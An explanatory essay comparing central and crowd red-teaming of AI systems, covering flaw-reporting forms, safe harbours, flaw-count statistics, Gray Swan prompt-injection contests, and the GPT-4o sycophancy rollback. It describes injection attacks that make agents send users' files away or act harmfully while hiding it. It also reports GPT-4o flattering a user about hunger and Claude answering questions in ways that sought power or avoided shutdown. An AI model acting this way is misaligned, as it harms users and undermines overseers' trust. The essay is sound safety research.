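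So the engineers write 100 valid requests, have a translator put each into Polish, and send both versions to the test copy of the agent. It refuses 8 of the English requests and 23 of the Polish ones. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points if the two sets are treated as independent. The engineers can now investigate the cause. Perhaps the model that reads the emails puts Polish explanations under the wrong reason for return. After fixing the flaw, they can run the same 200 requests again.

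The engineers found evidence for what the customer suspected, and neither could easily have done the other's part. She had ordered only one kettle, and sending the shop a hundred invented claims might have looked like fraud. The engineers had no reason to compare the two languages until she complained.

Some organised exercises have included comparisons like this in their rules. At DEF CON in 2023, the challenge on inconsistent treatment required participants to show the model's replies for both a majority and a minority group. It drew only 191 conversations, the fewest of the 21 challenges, possibly because making a comparison takes more work than getting a single bad reply. *To Err is AI (2024)* reports that the difference between a systematic flaw and a single failure became central to the judging at the 2024 event.

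Longpre and colleagues mention several related earlier efforts. Twitter offered a bounty for finding biases in its image-cropping program, and the group Queer in AI offered one for finding harms to queer people. Under a 2025 proposal called aggregated individual reporting, users would report problems with a released system, and the combined reports would serve as an evaluation of it. In 2026, outside researchers tested LinkedIn's search for job candidates for gender and racial bias, and their findings complemented the company's own evaluations. The study required planning and statistics, but the researchers did not need an invitation to join LinkedIn's internal testing.

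### Reporting a flaw in several models

A researcher whose attack works on three companies' models may not know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run or proposed by developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

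The 12 systems for reporting flaws differed widely. Only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, the AI Incident Database, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for security flaws. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53.

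Reporters want a short form and may give up on a long one. Developers want to know the version of the model, whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product, and where the person was, because laws differ by place. Yet most forms asked for only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Reporters and developers also differ on anonymity, which protects a nervous reporter but makes it harder to ask her a question or pay her.

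In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, their system for writing one report for many recipients. Suppose a researcher, testing only on her own accounts, finds that hidden text in a web page can make agents from three developers send a user's files to a stranger.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions. The researcher answers that the flaw has not yet caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. Her first two answers classify the report as a vulnerability report. It would have been a security incident if someone had already lost files to an attacker. An accidental failure that had harmed nobody would be a hazard. The later questions depend on this classification, so she doesn't have to fill in a section about injuries.

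She then enters the affected systems and, if she chooses, her name. After she selects the three models, FLARE-AI displays the developers' relevant policies, which help her explain what the agents should have refused to do. She describes the attack, how to reproduce it and what damage it could cause. She must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The extra detail is worth her time because three teams will have to repeat her test.

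At the end, she gets a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it without FLARE-AI keeping a copy and send it herself, or she can choose recipients from a list of dozens. When she names the three models, FLARE-AI suggests their developers as recipients, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and databases. Otherwise, she would have to fill in three or more forms, and a developer she forgot might never hear of the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors.

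Sharing the report more widely makes a leak more likely. If the researcher sends it to 12 organisations and each has a 2% chance of leaking it before the developers finish their repairs, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. She might therefore send it first to the three developers and CERT, and to public databases only after the repairs. Recipients also need to know whether she plans to publish, since this affects how urgently they must act. Of the 12 existing systems, only CERT and Google's bounty programme collected that information.

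FLARE-AI's designers worked with several of the organisations that would receive the reports, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and MITRE. Security researchers tested early versions using real flaws they had found. Those trials exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI's designers also made the comparison of the 12 other systems, so it is better evidence of the confusion reporters face than of how well FLARE-AI solves it.

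### Safe harbours

A researcher who completes a reporting form correctly can still get into trouble for the testing she did beforehand. Her attempts to hijack an agent look much like a criminal's, so the developer may close her account before she has finished. Under a safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue or ban her if she follows its rules for good-faith testing. She needs both promises, because without an account she can't repeat the test or check the fix.

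The rules usually define good faith by setting limits on the testing. In *Machine in the Middle*, a Gray Swan Arena contest, entrants could attack only the systems set up for the challenge, not Gray Swan's own. With a bounty, a researcher also has to distinguish what the company will pay for from what it permits. OpenAI doesn't pay for ordinary jailbreaks, but a researcher can't tell from that alone whether she may try them.

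A company's promise to testers doesn't bind other companies. OpenAI's bounty covers some attacks through connections between its agents and other companies' tools, but Help Net Security notes that researchers must obey those companies' terms. Similarly, a promise from the developer of the shop's model wouldn't stop the shop from suing a customer who tricked the agent into giving a real refund. To test a single agent, a careful tester may need permission from the model developer, the shop and the firm that runs the shop's email.

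Public law gives researchers some protection. The US Copyright Office has made limited research exceptions to a law that restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Longpre and colleagues write that OECD and EU initiatives promote immunity for researchers who act within authorised disclosure frameworks. Such immunity covers people who use an approved channel, but many AI companies lack a clearly defined one, according to a 2026 study of company policies that they cite. Other companies accept reports only about narrow kinds of security flaw. A researcher studying bias or false medical advice may therefore have no approved channel and no immunity.

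No company can waive the law on sexual abuse images of children. In some places, even holding an image as evidence that a model produced it may be a crime, whatever the researcher intended. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on such material. FLARE-AI stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the proper authorities if they answer yes to its question about such material.

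## How much each additional tester finds

A developer that lets outsiders test its systems still has to decide how many people to invite and when to stop paying for more.

### Rare failures and local ones

If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is one minus the chance of missing it every time:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the shop's agent gives dangerous advice about a heater once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 9.5% chance of revealing it. If the shop has 10,000 real conversations a day, the failure would occur about once every ten days. Each batch of tests adds less than the one before. The first 100,000 test conversations give a 63% chance of seeing the failure, the next 100,000 add 23 percentage points, and the third 100,000 add about 9.

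Some failures are rare overall only because they happen in one kind of place. Suppose the agent fails in 5% of conversations at shops that use a certain brand of order software, and nowhere else. If those conversations make up one in 5,000 of all the model's conversations, the overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000. A shop with that software that runs 100 test conversations has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding the failure. A central team that draws 10,000 conversations from the model's use as a whole has the same 9.5% chance as before. If the team's test set includes no such shop, it will not find this failure, however many tests it runs.

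The context argument is easy to overstate, because a local try is no better than a central try in the same setting. If there are 5,000 settings of equal size and local testers make 100 tries in each, they make 500,000 tries in total. A central team that spread as many tries over the same settings would find the failure with probability 99.3%. The local testers' advantage is that each shop already has its own software and records, and pays for its own hundred tries. A central team that heard about the order software could build a copy and find the failure just as quickly.

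### Testers who search alike

The assumption that attempts are independent often fails with real testers. Suppose only one hacking club in ten knows the trick that exposes a certain flaw, and each member of such a club has a 10% chance of using it. The average tester then has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If the organisers recruit a hundred people from a hundred different clubs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If they recruit all hundred from one club chosen at random, nine times out of ten nobody knows the trick, so the chance is about 10%, roughly the same as with ten independent testers.

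Dependence between attempts can also help. A tester learns from attempts that nearly succeed, so her hundredth may have much better odds than her first. The formula doesn't account for this learning.

Web browsers provide good evidence on how much the findings of insiders and outsiders overlap. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Company staff and outside bug hunters reported significantly different types of weakness, in different parts of the browsers. Only 4% to 12% of vulnerabilities were independently reported by more than one person, depending on the browser and on whether the flaw affected a version in general use or one still in development.

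These low figures suggest that another tester usually finds something new, but they are low partly because developers often fix a flaw before anyone else can find it. Chromium's developers took an average of 12 days to fix flaws in development versions and 81 days in versions already in general use. Most second reports also came soon after the first. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. A rush of early reports is therefore a poor guide to how fast later ones will arrive.

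### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two groups' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both groups missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish are in the next. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites earlier work that applied the method to software defects.

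Suppose a central team finds 40 flaws in the shop's agent, a crowd finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The crowd found a quarter of the team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, its 50 imply a total of

40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

Together the two groups have found 80 different flaws, which is 40% of the estimated total of 200, so about 120 remain. The estimate is sensitive to chance because it is based on only ten shared flaws. Seven shared flaws would have given a total of about 286, and thirteen would have given about 154.

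A bigger problem is that some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Groups with similar skills find the same easy flaws, which makes their coverage look better than it is. Suppose the agent has 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. The team finds 25 of the easy flaws and the crowd finds 40, so by chance they share about 10. Of the hard flaws, the team finds 15 and the crowd 10, and they probably share none. The totals are again 40 for the team, 50 for the crowd and 10 shared, so the formula again gives 200, but the true number is 1,100.

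Specialisation instead makes the estimate too high. If the team examines the payment tool while the crowd examines the agent's tone, they will find few of the same flaws, even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. The estimate will also be too high if staff fail to notice that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. The browser data suggest that errors in both directions occur in practice, since some flaws were much easier to find than others, and insiders and outsiders looked in different places.

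With a single crowd, the shop can use the Good-Turing estimate instead. If *n* reports have arrived and *f*₁ flaws appear in exactly one report each, the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is roughly

*f*₁ / *n*.

The reason is that a report would have been new to someone who had read all the others only if nobody else had reported the same flaw, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* reports. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians applied similar reasoning to animal species that collectors had missed and to words that Shakespeare never used in his known works.

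If the shop has 200 reports and 20 flaws appear only once, about one in ten of the next reports should describe a new flaw. The shop still can't tell how many flaws remain, because those new reports could come from a few moderately rare flaws or thousands of very rare ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine-learning systems, discusses Good-Turing alongside Chao's lower bound, which gives a rough minimum for the number of flaws remaining. The bound is the square of the number of flaws reported once, divided by twice the number reported exactly twice. If 10 flaws appear twice, the shop should expect at least 20² / (2 × 10), or 20, more flaws.

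Both estimates depend on deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good-Turing estimate to phrases that language models produced, and grouped the phrases by how many words they shared. With the finest grouping, nearly every phrase was its own type, and the estimated chance that the next phrase would be a new type stayed close to 100%. The shop would get the same result if it counted every new wording of a request for a second refund as a new flaw. Grouping reports by repair is more useful. If one change to the payment software would stop several attacks, those attacks count as one flaw.

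The shop's payment rules also affect the estimate. If it pays only the first person to report a flaw, people may not report flaws they think are already known. Too many flaws will then appear only once in the reports, and the estimated chance of finding a new flaw will be too high.

### Forecasting from attempts that fail

The estimates above use only successful attacks, but failures contain information too, because a request that a model refuses once may work on the five-hundredth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful reply, where a normal test would record only whether it did. If request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

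1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the earlier formula. When they differ, a few requests can account for most of the risk. Suppose the shop's agent receives 10,000 emails, of which 9,990 each have a one-in-a-million chance of fooling it and the other ten each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. The chance that at least one email fools the agent is about 10.5%, and it would be 9.6% with those ten emails alone.

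A forecast can therefore focus on the most dangerous requests. Jones and colleagues converted each request's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten highest scores in the test. Statistical theory suggests that, for such extreme scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises. They fitted that line and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

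They tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for such rare events, though a developer might make quite different decisions about a 1% risk and a 10% risk. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the danger of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

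In another experiment, Jones and colleagues came close to simulating thousands of application developers centrally. They had a language model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then used small samples of these prompts to forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, under the worst of them, to choose answers that sought power or avoided shutdown. On individual questions, their forecasts of that probability were off by an average of 0.05. But one model wrote every prompt, and the tests were multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what an agent with real tools would do.

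The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, so it cannot predict the failure at shops with a certain brand of order software if no test request comes from such a shop. Nor does it account for attackers who change tactics when an attack fails. The largest set was at most a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models process billions of requests a day. Local testers can help by supplying the kinds of requests that a forecast would otherwise miss.

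### Two large competitions

In Gray Swan's competitions, hundreds of people attack the same systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the spring 2025 contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports those of a later three-week contest.

| | Spring 2025 contest | Contest reported in 2026 |
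|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588, without exact duplicates |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot round |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In 2025, the crowd made every model fail in every scenario. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

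Many of these successes had a common source, because some attacks followed a template that needed only a small change to work in another scenario. One template made three Gemini models from 2024 and early 2025 fail in 45% to 58% of scenarios, and two other companies' models fail in 33%. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. Finding such a template reveals something important about several products, but the dozens of successes that follow mostly repeat the same discovery.

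The second contest was harder in that entrants could use only indirect injections and, in nearly every scenario, had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. They could choose among 18 scenarios with software tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 in which an agent operated a computer screen. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests had different rules, so comparing their success rates is a poor way to measure progress.

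Coverage varied more, with Claude Opus 4.5 failing in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro failing in all 37. DeepSeek V3.1 faced only 29 because it can't process images, and it failed in all of them. These figures measure coverage of the organisers' list, so the crowd may not have found all of Gemini's flaws. Once a model has failed in every listed scenario, coverage cannot show whether further testing is finding anything new.

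### Repeated successes and new flaws

For each model in the second contest, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so the last thousand attempts produced about as many successes as the first thousand. This does not show that the crowd kept finding new flaws at the same pace, because a crowd that kept repeating one attack that worked one time in twenty, with a word changed each time, would also produce a straight line.

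The two counts can differ widely, as the contest's figures show. Entrants made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8.5% succeeded, which is nearly 1,700 successes, or about 45 per scenario. They made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and about 60 succeeded, across 13 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so two attacks that differed by a comma both counted. They also noticed periods when successes against some models rose faster, and suggest that entrants had found a good strategy and were reusing it.

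Researchers who build automated attackers face the same problem. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) warns that a method can become very good at one successful attack and never find a different one. It therefore measures how many queries a method needs to find a given number of distinct successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time and scores how far each finding differs from known attacks. A contest could similarly plot distinct flaws against attempts. If the curve flattened while successes kept rising, the organisers would know they were mostly paying for repeats.

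The 2026 results suggest that a few entrants contributed far more than the rest. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One person supplied every attack in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the next three groups. Only the fifth group, which worked in three scenarios, came from several people.

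Gray Swan could not have invited only these four people, because it did not know beforehand who they would be. If it had picked 50 of the 464 entrants at random, it would have had about a 63% chance of missing all four. Past results could improve those odds, so an organiser might hold an open contest and then hire the best performers for longer work. It would still need newcomers, because the people who did best against last year's models may all rely on methods that worked on those models. Someone else might also have found the same templates a week later, so these figures may overstate the effect of losing any one of the four.

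The choice of target matters as well as the number of testers. Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A crowd that spends its time on the easiest model will report many successes but learn little about the stronger models.

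### What software bounties suggest

Software bounties offer a better test of whether more people find more distinct flaws, because they usually pay only for bugs that nobody has reported before. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined Raymond's claim using reward records from 35 public HackerOne programmes. The number of bugs found grew with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found.

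This suggests that the crowds on these programmes had not begun to run out of bugs. But some crowds might have been larger because the software had more bugs or the company paid more. The reward records probably also leave out people who searched and found nothing. A company that doubled its crowd by inviting people at random might well get fewer than twice as many bugs.

Individual researchers did run into diminishing returns. As a researcher found more bugs in one programme, the reward for each tended to rise, but the chance of finding another fell faster. On the fitted curve, the expected payoff from the nth bug is proportional to n^-0.45, so the tenth is worth about 35% of the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly. A researcher who has found the easy bugs in one company's software therefore does better by moving to another company's than by continuing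 to search the same software.

Most programmes also had a burst of discoveries soon after launch and then slowed, with the discovery rate falling to about 40% of its earlier level for each tenfold increase in a programme's age. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing one. Bounties compete for the same people, so a developer that launches one may draw some testers away from other developers' products. If thousands of small developers each opened a bounty, most would probably attract very few skilled researchers.

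Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers rather than working harder to keep successful ones. They also recommend drawing attention to major updates, when new bugs are likely. For an AI product, a change of model is an obvious time to do this. Their advice seems to conflict with the 2026 contest, where a few people produced most of the results. Both can be explained if the most productive people differ from one product to the next, or if each person soon runs out of things they can find. Neither study followed the same people for long enough to settle this.

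A company also pays staff to check reports that reveal no new flaws. If checking a report costs the shop £40 in staff time, and one valid report in ten describes a new flaw, then finding each new flaw costs £400 in checking, plus any reward. If the share falls to one in a hundred, the checking cost rises to £4,000 per new flaw. The shop should stop when the cost of finding the next flaw exceeds the loss that flaw would probably cause. That point might come very soon for minor faults in tone. Reading hundreds of duplicates might be worthwhile to find a flaw that could empty the refund account, although a daily limit on refunds would be cheaper.

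### People and programs

Software can make more attempts in an hour than a person can in a week, so an organisation with money for more testing might buy computer time instead of recruiting people. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, using Crucible, a free site run by their employer, the AI security vendor Dreadnode. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

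| How a user attacked a challenge | Share solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 76.9% |
| With both | 63.1% |

Much of the advantage could come from persistence. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, ten would solve a challenge about 18% of the time and 200 would solve it about 98% of the time. A program could therefore beat a person simply by continuing to try after the person stopped. Successful manual attacks were often much faster than automated ones, by a factor of about five on some challenges.

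The comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own methods, and someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the average visitor. Users who mixed the two methods may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would make the mixed approach look worse than it is. Mulla and colleagues inferred from timing and content which sessions were automated, partly using language models, and acknowledge that they probably misclassified some manual sessions. Attempts were also unevenly spread across users, with one user making 37,698.

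The challenges also had fixed goals and an automatic signal of success, which suits a program that tries thousands of variations. No Crucible challenge tested whether a program could detect an agent insulting Polish customers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red-teaming has no standard measure of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. The shop could follow this advice by using a program to run many tests of a problem that a customer has complained about, as it did when it compared refusals in Polish and English.

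Even a developer that relies entirely on programs has to choose whether to spend its budget on more attempts or better ones. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model with a better one that could write 10 to 100 times fewer attacks for the same money. Their forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. So a small trial can help with this choice, but it is far from reliable.

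Testing software also makes it easy for testers to run the same tests. If a thousand shops use the same tool with the same prompts, each learns whether its own agent fails on them. But the thousandth run reveals little new about the underlying model unless the shops add cases from their own orders, customers and complaints.

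## Whether distributed testers caught what central testing missed

A fair comparison would give central and distributed testers the same system and equal effort, and stop each group from seeing the other's results. Suppose the shop freezes one version of its refund agent. A team from the model developer attacks it for 100 hours, and a crowd of customers and outside researchers attacks it for a combined 100 hours. Staff who don't know where each report came from decide which flaws are serious, and count reports as one flaw if a single repair would fix them. The central team finds eight serious flaws and the crowd finds seven. Three are on both lists, so the crowd found four that the central team missed, and the central team found five that the crowd missed. Researchers could also use the overlap to make a capture-recapture estimate of how many flaws both groups missed.

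The crowd might have found its four additional serious flaws because of the extra 100 hours of testing rather than because of who the testers were. To check, the shop would need a second central team to test for another 100 hours. If that team added only one serious flaw to the first team's list, the crowd would look like it had a real advantage. But even if the crowd and the second team were equally good, five added flaws would split four to one or more unevenly about 38% of the time. One shop's result would therefore prove little, though a total of 40 to 10 across ten shops would be convincing.

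The published exercises all fall short of this, and several had no central team to compare with.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

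OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions, some on subjects such as maths and coding and others testing the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and habits, and they seemed to like it.

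OpenAI's own experts also chatted with the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. But OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so it had only a few people's unease to weigh against good numbers, and it launched the model.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Complaints followed, and some people began testing the model. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT praised the hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough evidence of a problem to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

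This case is weaker evidence for distributed testing than it first appears. The public had the same model as OpenAI's testers, but far more time with it. Users in the A/B test also had the same model, and their reactions counted in favour of releasing it. The closest thing to an early warning came from insiders.

The A/B test probably failed because it measured whether users liked the new version. Suppose 10,000 people try it, 600 click thumbs-up because they enjoy the flattery, and 30 are encouraged to do something harmful. If ten of those 30 click thumbs-down, the average rating still rises. OpenAI would learn more from a written complaint by any one of the 30 than from all 610 clicks. OpenAI had also just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes this may have contributed to the sycophancy. The same kind of feedback may therefore have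 helped cause the flaw and then helped the flawed model pass the test.

The case is weaker support for the knowledge argument, which holds that developers' lists of harms omit things users would recognise. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no test for it. A central team could have written one in advance, and after the rollback OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

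Users may have done more to persuade OpenAI to act than to discover the problem. A few experts had a vague impression that something was wrong, but OpenAI released the model anyway, then reversed the release after a weekend of public complaints. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when the ratings look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models and comment directly during an optional "alpha" phase before release. This would provide some of the benefit of wide use earlier, but the volunteers may differ from people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

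OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. So the users may have outperformed routine checks rather than a central red team. The outside study of bias in LinkedIn's candidate search offers a closer comparison with central testing, because LinkedIn had done its own evaluation of the search. The two sets of findings complemented each other, but that doesn't show how many serious flaws only the outsiders found.

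### Local languages and local insults

Some failures are hard for an outsider to see. During an exercise in Singapore, a Singaporean tester asked a model for a conversation between three prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of using drugs. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The tester flagged the reply as a racial stereotype. A tester in California might have passed it, since no word in it is offensive.

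Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran this exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries to test four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They had to write like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

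| Part of the exercise | Replies that testers flagged | Share that annotators accepted as biased |
|---|---|---|
| In person, in English | 829 | 49.2% |
| In person, in regional languages | 1,380 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 60.8% |

IMDA suggests that the gap between English and the regional languages indicates weaker safeguards outside English. That may be true, but the percentages measure how often an annotator agreed with a tester's flag. They aren't failure rates because, as at DEF CON in 2023, the testers chose what to flag. IMDA's staff judged the English replies, while an annotator from each country judged the replies in that country's language. If IMDA's staff were stricter about confirming flags, the same gap would appear even with identical safeguards.

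IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the accepted replies needed only one prompt. It takes this as a sign that bias is easy to elicit, but the scoring encouraged single-prompt attempts, since a success earned three points with one prompt and one point with three. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA acknowledges that a model may pick whichever group comes first, and suggests reversing the order to check for this.

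Before the exercise, the testers ranked the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. Indian participants added caste and South Korean participants added physical appearance, which a general list might lack. But only 9.5% of the accepted replies fell into the category for such additions. The rest concerned gender, geography, ethnicity or religion, and wealth, which any developer would already have on its list. Testers earned bonus points for covering the set categories, so the split partly reflects the rules. It still suggests that local experts mostly added new examples of familiar harms, such as the prisoners' names.

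IMDA had no results from central testing to compare with its own. It justified the exercise partly by arguing that most AI testing looks for North American and Western European biases, which is a good reason to expect gaps in central testing. To measure those gaps, someone would have to run the developers' own bias tests on the same four models and check which of the accepted replies those tests would have predicted.

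The next exercise allowed a better comparison between languages. In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries attacked simulated AI applications that each contained a secret. Each tester faced the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language. Testers succeeded by extracting the secret, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was offensive. IMDA (2026) sorted the attacks into four broad families and reported the share of attempts that worked.

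| What the attack relied on | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in understanding between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| The way a model breaks text into units | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social or cultural framing | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as some other task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

A company that tested only in English would badly underestimate the second kind of attack and overestimate the third. Vietnamese testers finished the easy challenges within 30 minutes but had much less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on systems set up in other regional languages. Testers therefore learn little about other Asian languages by testing one.

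These results come from two modest open models in mock applications, and they may not carry over to commercial products with stronger protection. If testers attempted the English version of a challenge first, what they learned may have helped them with the second version. The exercise also compared languages again, rather than comparing central with distributed testing. The organisers translated the challenges by machine and had the partner institutes check them. A developer's central team could do the same, although it would still need people who could think of attacks in Khmer or Lao.

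### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST's 2024 ARIA pilot, in which 457 people enrolled, comes closer to having a baseline because NIST tested the same applications in three ways. NIST sent each application a short script of fixed prompts, had red-teamers attack it, and had ordinary users carry out everyday tasks with it. NIST (2025) reports results for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

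| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but comparing the scores within each row shows that each application got its worst score from a different method. The travel planner looked almost faultless when tested with the script alone, and relying only on people would have missed how badly the meal planner could do.

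The meal planner's script probably did well because its eight prompts combined awkward requirements, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a fixed budget. Volunteers planning a meal they might actually cook had less reason to combine so many. A central team that thinks carefully about what could go wrong can therefore do better than a larger group, at least on failures it can foresee.

Ordinary users' answers to a questionnaire raised the television guide's score with them, while the experts who read their conversations gave a lower score of 3.58. The users' answers about whether the guide had revealed spoilers gave the lowest possible risk, 0, but their other answers suggest that they found it unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. NIST's instructions told red-teamers that withholding harmless information also counted as a failure, but only people who wanted to choose something to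 watch could judge whether the guide was useful. NIST designed this kind of field testing to show what people encounter in regular use, and how often and for whom it has good or bad effects.

The three methods did not get equal effort; the script for the television guide had only three prompts. The scores also average several judgements about each conversation, so they don't show whether the red-teamers and the script found the same flaws. After training to agree on standards, annotators decided in 49 of 267 judgements (18%) that an application had broken its rules, but NIST doesn't divide this figure by type of tester. For the pilot to test what each kind of tester misses, NIST would need to list each flaw and the method that found it.

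The follow-up exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference in Virginia on machine learning for security. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot and split them into two teams. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of systems including Meta's Llama and an avatar generator from Synthesia.

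The significance of the count of 139 in two days depends on what "new" meant and who checked. In The Decoder's example, Llama provided information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Outside researchers already knew by early 2024 that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, so at least some of the 139 may have been new ways to exploit a known weakness. Company representatives attended the exercise and could have compared the list with their own findings.

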